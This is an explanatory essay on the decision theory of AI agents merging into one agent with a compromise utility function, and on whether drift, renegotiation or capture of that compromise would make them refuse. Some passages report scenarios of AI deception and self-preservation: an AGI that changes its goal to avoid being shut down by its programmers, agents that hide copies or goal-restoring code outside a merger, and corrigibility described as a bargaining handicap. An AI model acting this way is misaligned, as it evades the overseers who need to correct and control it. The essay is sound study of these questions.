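# Would AI agents refuse to merge if they expected the compromise to change?

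## What it means for AI agents to merge

AI agents merge when two or more of them hand their resources to a single agent, built or modified to pursue a compromise between their goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai described the idea in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and it has been part of discussions of how AI systems might cooperate ever since. The idea is appealing because two systems with different goals could cooperate without a court to enforce their agreement, since neither would still exist as a separate agent that could break it.

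Merging works only as long as the merged agent keeps to the compromise. If the two agents expect the compromise to change after they have given up their resources, each may prefer to stay separate. The terms for this problem come from decision theory and bargaining theory.

### Goals, weights and outside options

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The gaps between the numbers show how much risk the agent would take to get what it prefers. Since agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, decision theorists usually assume that an agent will choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

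Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines an AI that finds an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which the AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3 units, and the AI is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination. Trying the guess has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so the AI tries it.

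Suppose two AIs find the safe, each 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. This is its outside option, what an agent expects to get if it does not merge. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, the new agent gives each guess a probability of only 45%. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the 2 that the dollar would bring elsewhere, so the merged agent leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can work this out beforehand, so both refuse to merge.

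The merged agent's own goal is the compromise utility function, usually a weighted sum of the original ones. For two agents A and B it has the form

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where the weight w, a number between 0 and 1, says how much A's utility counts. At w = 0.5 the merged agent will give up one unit of B's utility to gain one unit of A's. At w = 0.6 it will give up as much as one and a half. The weights mean little until the two sides have also agreed on scales. If A doubled every number in its utility function, its preferences would stay exactly the same, but its pull on the compromise would double.

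The formula does not specify w. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two superintelligences combining their values in proportion to their strength, or to their chances of winning a war. A weighted sum also may not leave both sides better off than their outside options. In another of Dai's examples, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, and a second AI has the same kind of goal for staples. An agent that maximizes the sum of the two will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if it is only slightly better. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge, though a lottery between the goals might persuade it.

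### Dai's argument for merging

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considers two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but raise agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees do not fully share the interests of the owners they act for. Agency costs are ongoing because a company has to keep monitoring its managers.

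Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai argues that merging is more attractive for them than for corporations. By merging, he roughly means that the two create a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Trading would incur the same costs as it does for corporations, but merging avoids the permanent agency costs because the new AI has no private interests to keep in check. Each original AI has to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function, which Dai expects to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

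Dai concludes from this that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with control over everything the members had. Minds that cannot merge this way might reach the same result if they can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to maximize the same combined function, with a trusted third party to check that everyone does. Dai notes that this second route may stop one step short of a singleton, because when only two such groups are left, no third party remains to do the checking.

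Dai's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that one check is enough. The agency costs disappear permanently only if the new AI keeps maximizing the function it started with, and Dai assumes in his message that it will. If the goal can change later, something like agency costs returns, and the original AIs are no longer there to do anything about it.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai says that AIs will likely coordinate far more easily and at a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. He infers that they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, although the economist Robin Hanson had hoped they would. He also infers that some approaches to AI safety would put an AI at a disadvantage. He thinks that a corrigible AI, meaning one that humans can shut down or change, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not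 corrigible, or not in the same way. He does not explain why, but one reason is that the partner would be giving its resources to an agent whose goal outsiders could rewrite. His later argument therefore includes a case in which the prospect of change prevents a merger.

### Secure joint construction

Dai described how two AIs that do not trust each other could merge. He adapted a procedure that Tim Freeman, another participant in these early discussions, had proposed for the narrower purpose of letting an AI prove which source code it runs. An AI cannot prove this by showing a file, since it may be running something else. In Freeman's procedure, the AI builds a replacement for itself from scratch while the other side watches, then hands its resources to the replacement and shuts down. The other side knows which code the replacement runs because it watched the construction. In Dai's version,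 both AIs hand their resources to the same new machine. He called the underlying technique secure joint construction.

The procedure begins with bargaining. The AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a program, including the compromise utility function and its weights. Secure joint construction does not help them reach this agreement. Dai acknowledged this when critics pressed him, saying that he was trying to do away with courts and that bargaining was a separate problem. That problem may be serious. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each AI commits before it learns of the other's commitment, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

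Once they have a design, the two AIs build the new machine together. Each monitors the construction and checks that the machine will run the agreed program and nothing else.

Then they transfer their resources to the new machine. If A transfers first, B might keep its own resources and abandon the merger. Dai's solution is to build a protection into the machine, which carries out the compromise only when it holds the resources of both AIs. If only one has transferred, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone, so neither loses by going first or gains by holding back. When both transfers are complete, the original AIs shut down.

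Dai also described the procedure as a small game built on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before playing, each player submits a program to a construction service. The service builds one machine for each distinct program, and each player may then let a machine make its moves. Both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over their moves and defects otherwise. Neither can then gain by changing course alone, because a player who keeps its own moves faces a machine that defects. A merger can therefore produce cooperation that the players could not reach separately.

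In the game, the service never fails. Real agents would need a construction site that neither could sabotage, and Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the technology would exist. They would also need to know that the transfer was complete. An agent could appear to merge while keeping a hidden copy of itself, or a subordinate system loyal to its old goal, outside the merger.

Even if all of this works, the two AIs have verified only that a particular machine, at the moment it takes over, runs a particular program with a particular compromise utility function in it. They have not verified what the machine will pursue a year or a century later. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on LessWrong, separates the question of how a system could prove what code it is running now from the question of how it could prove what code it will run in the future. In reply to the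 first, a contributor called Max H points out that the code running on a machine is an empirical fact. One could, for instance, connect a debugger to the processor and read out the memory. No one can check future code this way. The builders can inspect the safeguards they put in against later changes, but they can only predict whether those safeguards will hold against a machine that learns, redesigns itself or builds successors.

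### Trading, dividing and averaging

Other arrangements, such as trade, resemble a merger but raise different problems. When two agents trade, both continue to exist with their own goals and resources, and each can stop trading when the terms no longer suit it, an option that agents lose once they merge.

Agents can also divide resources and remain separate. *Values handshakes* mentions a treaty that gives each of two superintelligences half the universe, but calls merging the more attractive option for superintelligences that trust each other. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control?* describes a more detailed division, in which a ruling AI enforces a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, leaving the rest to humans. Each of the two keeps its own goal and decides how to use its share.

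The last confusion comes from the word "merging". Engineers use "model merging" to mean averaging the parameters of neural networks trained from a common starting point, to combine their skills. These parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine a network's output, are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the weight w in a compromise. Averaging them does not generally average the networks' goals, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. The networks also do not bargain. An engineer chooses which ones to average, and they have no resources to hand over and no outside option. To merge two neural-network agents in Dai's sense, someone would have to find or reconstruct each agent's goal and train a new system to pursue a weighted average of the two.

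There seems to be no public example of AI systems merging, and recent writing treats it as something that may happen later. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, two rival AIs, one American and one Chinese, build a successor whose values are a mixture of their own. *AI 2027 Response* accepts that they might have an incentive to do so and doubts mainly that they could enforce and carry out the plan. The Center on Long-Term Risk says only that powerful AIs "might be able to" make credible commitments, for example through subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Related research is still largely theoretical. In AXRP's episode 49, a February 2026 interview, Caspar Oesterheld discusses program equilibrium, the study of games whose players are programs that can read one another's source code. Dai once conjectured that such programs can achieve the same forms of cooperation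 as agents that can merge securely.

### A numerical example

Suppose that agents A and B each expect 40 units of value if they stay apart, and will have 100 units to share if they merge. The merger surplus is the total under the merger minus the sum of their outside options, or 100 − (40 + 40) = 20. It comes from resources they no longer use for bargaining, guarding against each other and perhaps fighting. They agree on equal weights and an initial split of 50/50, so each expects to gain 10.

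*Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a similar calculation for two human movements, deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If they fight until one side takes everything, each has an expected value of 50. If they compromise, each gets 60 for certain, because the animal welfarists can choose the methods that least offend the deep ecologists. This surplus exists because the two sets of values are not complete opposites.

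In the example of A and B, an agent with a weight of 0.5 gets 50 units and one with a weight of 0.6 gets 60. Maximizing a weighted sum does not always divide the units in proportion to the weights. If every unit were worth as much to an agent as the one before, even a weight of 0.51 would bring A all 100 units, since each unit would add slightly more to the sum if it went to A. The shares follow the weights only if each additional unit is worth less to the agent that receives it. With logarithmic utility, for example, the merged agent chooses A's share x to maximize w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(100 − x), where w is A's weight, and the maximum is at exactly x = 100w. Comparing expected units is still a usable simplification, but it slightly overstates the value of any merger with an uncertain outcome, because agents of this kind also dislike risk.

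Both agents gain from any split that gives each more than 40 units, which means any split between 40/60 and 60/40. At 50/50, each has a margin of 10 units. If A expects its share to average less than 40 over the life of the merged agent, it does better by staying separate, even if the initial split is fair.

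## The argument from foresight, premise by premise

In the example, A and B each gain 10 units from an equal merger, as long as the merged agent keeps to the equal weights. The argument that they would refuse starts from the possibility that it will not. It has five premises:

1. The compromise may change after the merger.
2. The agents foresee this before they merge.
3. They cannot undo the merger.
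4. For at least one of them, the expected loss from the change is larger than its gain from merging.
5. No side payment or contract term can make up this loss.

If all five premises hold, at least one agent does better by staying apart, so it refuses to merge. One refusal prevents the merger, because merging requires both agents' resources.

No published source seems to combine all five premises. Dai came closest in 2008, describing AIs that work out what a merged agent would do and refuse to create it. But the compromise in his examples never changes, and his AIs object to the merged agent as it would be from the start. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* contains the first two premises in a narrow form, where it discusses merging with an AI that humans can rewrite. Dai does not discuss there how large the loss would be or whether the AI could compensate its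 partner. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a similar choice, in which two people, companies or states consider building a machine to act for both and bargain over how much it will prioritize each side's interests. It argues that a fixed weighted sum of those interests can waste value when the two sides hold different beliefs, which is a reason to want the weights to change.

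### Whether the compromise can change, and change back

The main objection to the first premise is that an agent normally has a reason to keep its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. It has to judge the switch by which goal would lead to more paperclips, because that is its current goal, so it will probably stay with paperclips. For the same reason, a merged agent with equal weights would turn down a proposal to adopt weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Forethought's *AGI and lock-in*, a report on how long an AGI could keep institutions and values stable, also discusses digital error correction and redundancy as technical means of keeping a goal intact, along with reasons why an AGI's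 goals might drift anyway.

Miller and colleagues derive a rule from the paperclip case that also allows for exceptions. A rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better, which can happen when others can see the change and will treat the AGI better as a result. In the story that opens their paper, the paperclip AGI expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to care about them, but it knows that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it cuts the weight on paperclips to a third to reassure the rest of humanity. After a long competition with thousands of rival AGIs, paperclips have only a small percentage of the weight.

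The AGI in the story judges each change by the goal it holds at the time, so it never has to check later changes against its first goal. A merged agent that deals with powerful outsiders could trade away parts of its compromise in the same way. Without such outsiders, it lacks this reason to change. Miller and colleagues say that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would likely leave its utility function alone. Dai's singleton would be in that position, so the first premise needs some other cause of change there, such as errors in copying the goal or flaws in the original design.

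The second premise requires only that at least one agent expect to lose from a change in the compromise. That agent can rely on probabilities, without knowing what will change or when. If A expects the compromise to hold but B expects it to change to B's disadvantage, B refuses regardless of A's confidence. If neither foresees a loss, they merge, and the argument does not apply to them, even if the merger later goes badly.

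The reason an agent has to keep its goal also supports the third premise. Once the weights have moved to 0.7 and 0.3, the merged agent judges by those weights, so it sees a return to equal weights as a loss. It now has the same motive to protect the altered compromise that it had to protect the original. The original agents cannot intervene because they have shut down. In Dai's procedure, the shutdown is meant to stop either side from cheating, but it also makes the merger hard to reverse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that the ability of AI systems to make commitments can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high.

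### Solving the decision from the last stage

To decide whether to merge, each agent has to work out what would happen afterwards. One way to do this is backward induction, which solves a sequence of choices by starting with the last one and reasoning back to the first. Miller and colleagues apply it to a two-step game between an AGI and a woman called Alice. The AGI wants Alice to play Nice rather than Mean, so it promises her a reward if she plays Nice. Alice chooses first, and the AGI then decides whether to pay. Once she has played Nice, the AGI gains nothing by paying her, so it would keep the reward. Alice anticipates this and plays Mean. The AGI would rather have paid the reward and had her play Nice, but its promise is not credible.

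A decision tree can represent the merger. At the first fork, A and B each choose whether to merge. If either declines, the branch ends and each gets 40 units. If both accept, the new agent takes over their resources, and chance determines the outcome at a second fork. On one branch the compromise holds and each side gets 50. On the other it changes, and A's side gets, say, 70 and B's side 30. If the merger were reversible, this second branch would lead to another fork, where B could take its resources back and leave.

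If the merger is reversible, B will leave at the last decision point, because it gets 40 by leaving and only 30 by staying. As long as B can leave without penalty and its resources are still intact, the worst outcome of merging is that B ends up back where it started. It therefore loses nothing by trying, however likely the change is.

If the merger is irreversible, B cannot leave after the change and has to take the 30. Let p be the probability B assigns to the change. Merging is then worth 50 × (1 − p) + 30 × p to B, or 50 − 20p. This equals 40 when p is 0.5, so at the first fork B merges if p is below 0.5 and refuses if it is above. If B could leave but would keep only 35 of its 40 units, it would refuse only when p was above two thirds.

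The same calculation works for other shares. If the change would leave B with s units, B refuses when p is greater than 10 / (50 − s), where 10 is its gain from a merger that holds. This assumes linear utility, meaning that each unit is worth as much to B as the one before. Under logarithmic utility, B refuses at lower values of p.

| B's share after the change | B refuses if the change is likelier than (linear utility) | B refuses if the change is likelier than (logarithmic utility) |
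|---|---|---|
| 40 | never refuses | never refuses |
| 35 | 67% | 63% |
| 30 | 50% | 44% |
| 20 | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 25% | 14% |
| 0 | 20% | refuses at any chance |

The bottom right entry arises because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent with strictly logarithmic utility would never accept any chance of ending with nothing, but most agents would be less cautious.

B makes all these comparisons with the utility function it has before the merger. The merged agent may be satisfied with a 70/30 split, but B cares only about how much of its own goal the merged agent will achieve.

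### Four cases

The simplest kind of change harms both sides equally. Suppose the merged agent comes to pursue something that neither A nor B wanted, and part of the 100 units is lost to both. At a loss of 20%, the remaining 80 units give each side 40, the same as it would have had alone. The agents therefore merge only if they expect to lose no more than 20%. With linear utility, a certain loss of 20%, a 40% chance of losing half and a 20% chance of losing everything are equivalent. If the expected loss is greater than 20%, the fourth premise holds for both agents. The fifth then holds too, because the merger is worth less than the 80 units they would have apart, so neither has a gain it could use to compensate the other.

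A small risk can reach this limit if it continues for long enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each period that the compromise is lost for good, and only the final state counts. The chance that the compromise survives n periods is 0.99^n. After 22 periods it is 80.2%, just enough to make merging worthwhile, and after 23 it is 79.4%, so the agents refuse. Merging stays worthwhile over a longer period if the merged agent produces value evenly along the way, because the early periods are fairly safe. The agents would then accept a merger planned to last 45 periods and refuse one of 46. Agents that care about the distant future need much lower risks. If only the state after 1,000 periods counts, the chance of loss in each period must stay below about 0.022%, or one in 4,500.

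In the third case, the change favors one side. Both agents expect A to end with 70 units and B with 30. A is eager to merge because it would gain 30 units, but B refuses because it would have 40 units on its own. The shares still add up to 100, which is 20 more than the two agents would have separately, so A could give B more than 10 units and still come out well ahead. B's refusal therefore follows from the expected change only if something prevents A from compensating B.

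In the fourth case, the agents expect a large change but do not know whom it will favor. The split will be 80/20 or 20/80, with equal probability. An agent with linear utility values this gamble at (80 + 20) / 2 = 50, the same as a compromise that never changes, so it merges. An agent with logarithmic utility averages the logarithms of 80 and 20, which gives the logarithm of 40. It therefore values the gamble the same as a sure 40, which is what it gets by staying apart, so it is indifferent between merging and not merging. If the possible splits were slightly more unequal, at 81/19 or 19/81, two agents with logarithmic utility would both refuse.

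Compensation works differently in this last case. When both agents have logarithmic utility, each values the merger as much as a certain 40 units, for a total of 80. The risk eliminates the whole surplus of 20, even though there will be 100 units whatever happens. If A paid B anything in advance, A would end up below its outside option. Only a contract term that removed the risk would help, such as one requiring the favored side to give the other 30 units once the outcome is known. But by then only the merged agent could make the transfer, so the term is a promise that it will return to the equal split, which the agents already doubted.

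### What could prevent compensation

The four cases show that an unstable compromise does not by itself lead to refusal. Two agents may fully expect the weights to move and still merge because the expected loss is small, neither minds the risk, or the side that gains can compensate the side that loses. The argument depends most on its fourth and fifth premises. The agents can check the fourth by arithmetic once they have their estimates. Whether the fifth holds depends mainly on what compensation they can offer each other and when.

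Timing is the most obvious difficulty. If A offers B a larger share of what the merged agent will produce, B has to rely on the merged agent, whose conduct it distrusts, to deliver that share. A change that can move the weights from 0.5 to 0.7 can also cancel the extra share. Compensation given before the merger and kept out of the merged agent's reach avoids this problem, but it has to be large enough, and A has to be able to provide it. A may not own anything useful to B until the two have combined their resources.

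The agents may also disagree about which of them should compensate the other. Suppose A expects the compromise to shift in B's favor and leave A with 30, while B expects the reverse. Each would then want at least 10 units from the other before merging, and no single transfer can satisfy both. They may forgo a surplus of 20 even though at least one of them is wrong about how the compromise would change.

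*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists devices that can enforce commitments between agents, including escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts. An escrow holder or a court would have to outlast the merger and remain strong enough to enforce the commitment against the merged agent. That may be possible when two small agents merge in a world with many others, but it is harder to imagine when the merged agent controls most of what there is. An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have joined. It protects the parties as they enter the merger, as does the protection that Dai builds into the new machine, but it doesn't govern what happens afterwards.

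A promise from A would not settle the matter either. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of AI agents that promise what they cannot deliver, describes a type of broken promise it calls an agentive failure, in which someone else would have to perform the promised action and the agent has no power to delegate it. An example is an agent telling a user that a colleague will call back. This type reflects a standard result in the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another. If A promises that the merged agent will look after B, A is making a promise on behalf of a different agent, which will act after A is gone. A and B can do more than promise, since they design the merged agent together, but B's protection then depends on how well the design lasts.

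### Would rational agents simply precommit?

A 2017 LessWrong discussion contains a direct reply to this kind of argument. One contributor had claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, because each could fake the source code it shows the other. Another, cousin_it, replied that war wastes resources, so rational agents would predict its outcome and divide things accordingly without fighting. The simplest way would be to merge into an agent with a combined utility function, weighted by what each could have done to the other. For example, if a paperclip maximizer has a button that would destroy half of what its rival values, the merged agent will care more about paperclips. cousin_it did not expect rational agents to miss a gain that both could have, and argued that a theory under which they predictably do so should not be called a theory of rationality.

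Another participant cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational states to private information and to commitment problems, in which a mutually beneficial agreement fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. This participant thought cousin_it had dismissed commitment problems, and saw no clear reason to think either that superintelligence brings the ability to commit or that it doesn't. cousin_it suggested that two AIs could settle their dispute with a simulated war, or a real one confined to 1% of the universe, and precommit to accept the result. Sufficiently rational agents should be able to precommit, cousin_it said, but the bar for "sufficiently rational" was quite high, closer to a mathematical ideal than to human beings.

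This answer makes the ability to commit part of what "rational" means. Agents who are rational in this sense will not forgo a mutual gain, but it doesn't follow that any AI will be rational in this sense. Suppose A and B choose well among their options but cannot bind the agent they create. If B foresees a 70/30 split with no compensation, it can get 30 by merging or 40 by not merging, so it makes no mistake by refusing. Both would prefer a merger that stayed at 50/50, but that is not one of their options.

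The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that players cannot reach cooperation there through talk or non-binding promises, and that cooperation can fail for lack of credible commitments even when nobody is hiding information. A later discussion on LessWrong gave an example about war. Two countries both know that the first would have a 90% chance of conquering the second, and that fighting would cost each a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the first country winning on nine of the sides. But if nothing enforces the result, the first country will attack anyway when it loses the roll. Rolling would therefore raise the second country's chance of defeat from 90% to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, so it has good reason to refuse.

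cousin_it also sketched a merger procedure much like Dai's, in which the AIs would transfer their resources gradually, with every step arranged so that a deviation by one side would help the other. This protects them from each other during the handover but not afterwards, when neither of them is there to respond to a deviation.

Whether AIs could bind themselves more reliably than humans do is partly an engineering question. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, goes through the available methods and concludes that each has potentially serious drawbacks, though one or more of them may well succeed in particular circumstances. The survey mostly considers agents that stay separate. Some of the methods become weaker once the agents have merged:

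- **Reputation and punishment.** An agent may keep its word because others can punish it later or refuse to deal with it. After a merger, A and B are no longer there to do either. Leskelä adds that a record of honesty at low stakes says little about conduct when the stakes are high enough for one side to eliminate the others.
- **Transparency.** Agents with simple, readable designs could inspect each other's intentions. Systems that come out of large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Even a readable agent could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection.
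- **An arbitrator.** Several agents could jointly build a much more capable system to verify their commitments. The cost would have to come out of the gains from cooperation, which for A and B means less than 20 units in total.
- **Automatic mechanisms.** A device that reacts to simple triggers is easy to check, but it probably could not represent a contract as complex as a compromise between two goals, and it copes badly with events that no one planned for.
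- **Delegation.** An agent can hand its bargaining to a delegate with different incentives. A merged agent is a delegate of this kind for both sides, and the others must already have reason to believe that it will keep the incentives it was given.

Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behavior that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. A merged agent could meet this definition by being open and sincere about its plan to keep equal weights, and still be wrong about what it will do in a century. Leskelä allows for such errors and says only that they should ideally be too small to affect the bargaining, but they may be large enough to affect it when a merger has to last. If the chance of failure is 1% per period, the limit is still 22 periods even when the agent is honest.

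The survey also describes how the difficulty could shrink over time. Early AI systems might be poor at making commitments even if they outperform humans at most other things. They might later redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, partly because transparency would allow more gains from trade. Two agents that expected this would have a reason to postpone merging rather than rule it out.

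## Drift, renegotiation and capture

The compromise between two merged agents can change in three ways. Drift is a change in what the merged agent pursues that no party chose. Renegotiation is a change that results from new bargaining after the merger. Capture is a change that systematically favors one original side.

A single change can be both drift and capture, because drift describes how a change comes about and capture describes whom it helps. If small errors raise A's weight as often as they lower it, they are drift but not capture. If they usually raise A's weight, perhaps because the merged agent is a modified version of A, they are also capture, even though nobody planned them. A change counts as capture only if it favors one side systematically rather than by luck, meaning that someone who understood the merged agent well enough could have predicted which side would gain on average.

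| Change | Who causes it | Effect on value | What the agents can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No one. It comes from errors, learning or outside pressure | Often destroys value, since a garbled goal may serve neither side | How likely it is, but usually not whom it will hurt |
| Renegotiation | Anyone who can still bargain after the merger | Mostly moves value, minus the cost of bargaining | The direction, if they know who will have the stronger position |
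| Capture | One side, its allies or a bias in the design | Moves value to one side, sometimes with losses on the way | The direction, though perhaps not the size |

Bargaining tends to preserve the total weight on the original goals. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences". A paperclip maximizer in a coalition gives up some of its weight on paperclips only because another agent will take some on. Drift doesn't preserve the total in this way. A copying error can lower the weight on paperclips without making any other agent care about them more, so no agent gains that could have compensated the paperclip maximizer before the merger.

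A small change in the weights does more harm when the value of additional units falls more slowly. With logarithmic utility, B falls to its outside option when A's weight reaches 0.6. With square-root utility, this happens at about 0.55, and with linear utility, any weight above 0.5 leaves B with nothing. Agents with linear utility should therefore worry about errors in the weights that would barely affect agents with logarithmic utility.

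### Better methods, faulty copies and factions

The definitions are hardest to apply when the merged agent learns something useful. Suppose it discovers a technique that doubles what each unit spent on A's goal achieves, while the weights stay equal. With logarithmic utility, it keeps spending 50 units on each goal, because the doubling adds the same constant to A's utility at every split. With square-root utility, it shifts to 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B. With linear utility, it spends everything on A.

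In the square-root case, B ends up below its outside option even though the compromise has not changed. The merged agent is still doing what A and B built it to do, so there has been no drift, renegotiation or capture, and the first premise does not hold. B might still refuse to merge if it expected most discoveries to help A. If the discovery is equally likely to help either side, B is better off merging. Its prospects are then worth as much to it as a certain 75 units, compared with about 58 if it stayed separate and had the same even chance of making the discovery for its own goal.

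Learning becomes drift when it changes the goal itself. Forethought's report *AGI and lock-in* points out that an AI has to specify most goals in terms of other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goal when those concepts shift. For instance, an agent that has promised to protect a species may later adopt a biology that classifies living things differently. It could then apply the promise in several ways, and B might have accepted only one of them.

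A successor that copies the goal with errors is a plainer case of drift. An error in the weight w moves value from one side to the other. If the error is in the description of B's utility function, B may lose its whole 50 units without any gain to A, because the merged agent still spends those units, but on something B never wanted. A complicated goal has more places for such an error, so if B's goal is much more complicated than A's, B can foresee that it is more likely to be harmed.

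Redundant storage protects well against random errors. Suppose each stored copy of the goal has a 1% chance of going wrong in each period, and the merged agent resets all copies to match the majority at the end of the period. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Five copies, but not three, would keep the risk below the 0.022% limit for a merger judged after 1,000 periods. This works only if the errors are independent. If the successor learns its goal through training instead of copying it from a file, one flaw in the training can put the same error into every copy.

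Renegotiation is possible when the former parties survive as factions. Suppose the merged agent has one part descended from A and another from B, and each still cares mainly about its old goal. The original terms gave each side its outside option plus half the surplus, or 40 + 10 = 50. Later, A's faction runs most of the shared infrastructure and could leave with 60 units, while B's could leave with 20. If they bargain again by the same rule, A's faction gets 60 + 10 = 70 and B's gets 20 + 10 = 30.

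No value disappears in this renegotiation, and neither faction has to cheat. The outcome is also capture if B could have foreseen that A's part would end up running the infrastructure. Surviving factions weaken the third premise too, since a faction that can bargain may also be able to leave. But leaving would help B little here, because what it could take with it has shrunk from 40 units to 20.

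### Who can reopen the deal

If both original agents shut down after the handover and one coherent agent remains, that agent has nobody inside the merger to renegotiate with and no reason to bargain with itself. New terms can then come only from subagents that unexpectedly survived, the humans behind the original agents, or outside parties.

Humans could change the compromise if they can still retrain the merged agent or switch it off, as they could with a corrigible AI. The company that built A could use this power to demand a larger weight for A's goal, even if A is trustworthy and B has checked the merged agent's code.

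Miller and colleagues describe how an outside party could reopen a deal. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and both change their utility functions to weight the two products equally. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. The two agree because they expect peace to bring so many extra thumbtacks that it scores higher than war on their current utility function, even if no paperclips remain. The former paperclip maximizer has agreed to both changes and now works against its original goal.

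A single merged agent with the same half-and-half goal would reason in the same way. Suppose war would leave 30 units for paperclips and 30 for thumbtacks, while giving in would leave none for paperclips and 70 for thumbtacks. With equal weights and linear utility, war is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35, so the agent gives in. The thumbtack side gains without doing anything, and the paperclip side loses everything. The agent's loyalty to the compromise doesn't protect the paperclip side, because the agent maximizes the weighted total, and under the threat that total is higher if it gives up paperclips.

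As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximizer accept some weight on thumbtacks only if its new utility function includes a clause making it unwilling ever to change again in a way that its original utility function would count as a loss. With this clause, the agent in the numerical case would go to war, and the two sides would share 60 units instead of the 70 they could have had. A partner will also hesitate to rely on an agent that keeps referring back to its old goal, since the next change might remove the weight on thumbtacks.

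An original agent could also arrange before the merger for the compromise to change afterward, without any later bargaining. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that really changes its utility function but hides a virus near its code to restore the old function later. By then the AGI no longer wants the old function back, so the virus has to act against its will. An original agent that did this in a merger would be deliberately capturing the merged agent, which would be as much a victim as B. The merged agent would use resources to search for such devices, and B would count both those resources and the remaining risk against the merger.

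### Ngo's argument for keeping some power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts mergers even when no errors or outsiders are involved. He compares a merger to a marriage. If each spouse is in charge of some decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, for example when they had no chance to talk first. They could avoid this if one spouse decided everything and gave full consideration to the other's wishes. This could be Pareto optimal, meaning that neither could do better without the other doing worse. But the other spouse would object, because whoever holds all the power no longer has an incentive to keep considering the other's wishes.

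Ngo therefore expects each agent to want to keep some power, even if this is sometimes inefficient. He sees the same tradeoff in countries that tolerate the waste of democratic competition because it gives those in office a reason to serve everyone else.

An agent with a reasonable way to share control will turn down some mergers that it would otherwise have accepted. In the example of A and B, suppose that shared control wastes 8 of the 20 units of surplus, so that each side gets 46. Under unified control, each gets 50 if the compromise holds, but B gets only 30 if A's side captures it. With linear utility, B prefers shared control once the probability of capture exceeds 20%, because 50 − 20 × 0.2 = 46. When B's only alternative was to stay apart, the threshold was 50%.

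The common reply is that a merged agent whose only goal is the weighted sum has no earlier goal to return to, and has the usual reason to protect its current one. This makes it unlike a spouse with all the power, who had a goal of their own before the marriage and can return to it. Dai replied to Ngo along these lines and pointed to secure joint construction as a way to build such an agent.

Ngo answered that this works only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If each agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, they can learn by watching the construction which network they have built, but not what it will pursue. Ngo is mainly interested in this situation, in which the agents have to build a merger out of themselves as they already are. One way to do so is the cake-sharing rule that one person cuts and the other chooses, which protects both without putting either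 in charge.

Human mergers seem to fit this answer. Ngo notes that companies combine fairly easily because each has something close to a simple stated aim, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the rulers' fairly simple interests stood in for everyone else's confused ones. AIs might give themselves explicit goals to make merging easier, and because such goals are also easier to protect against drift and manipulation. The reply to Ngo would then hold again, provided the agents write down their goals correctly.

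Agents may also misstate their preferences. In Ngo's example, two agents bargain over a cake and one says that it needs a larger piece because it gets very angry without one. Even if this begins as a lie, the agent could then use secure joint construction to replace itself with an agent that really does get angry, and so "prove" that the claim was true all along. Miller and colleagues give a similar case in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that rewrites its utility function so that it would suffer enormously from getting less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents do this, they get nothing.

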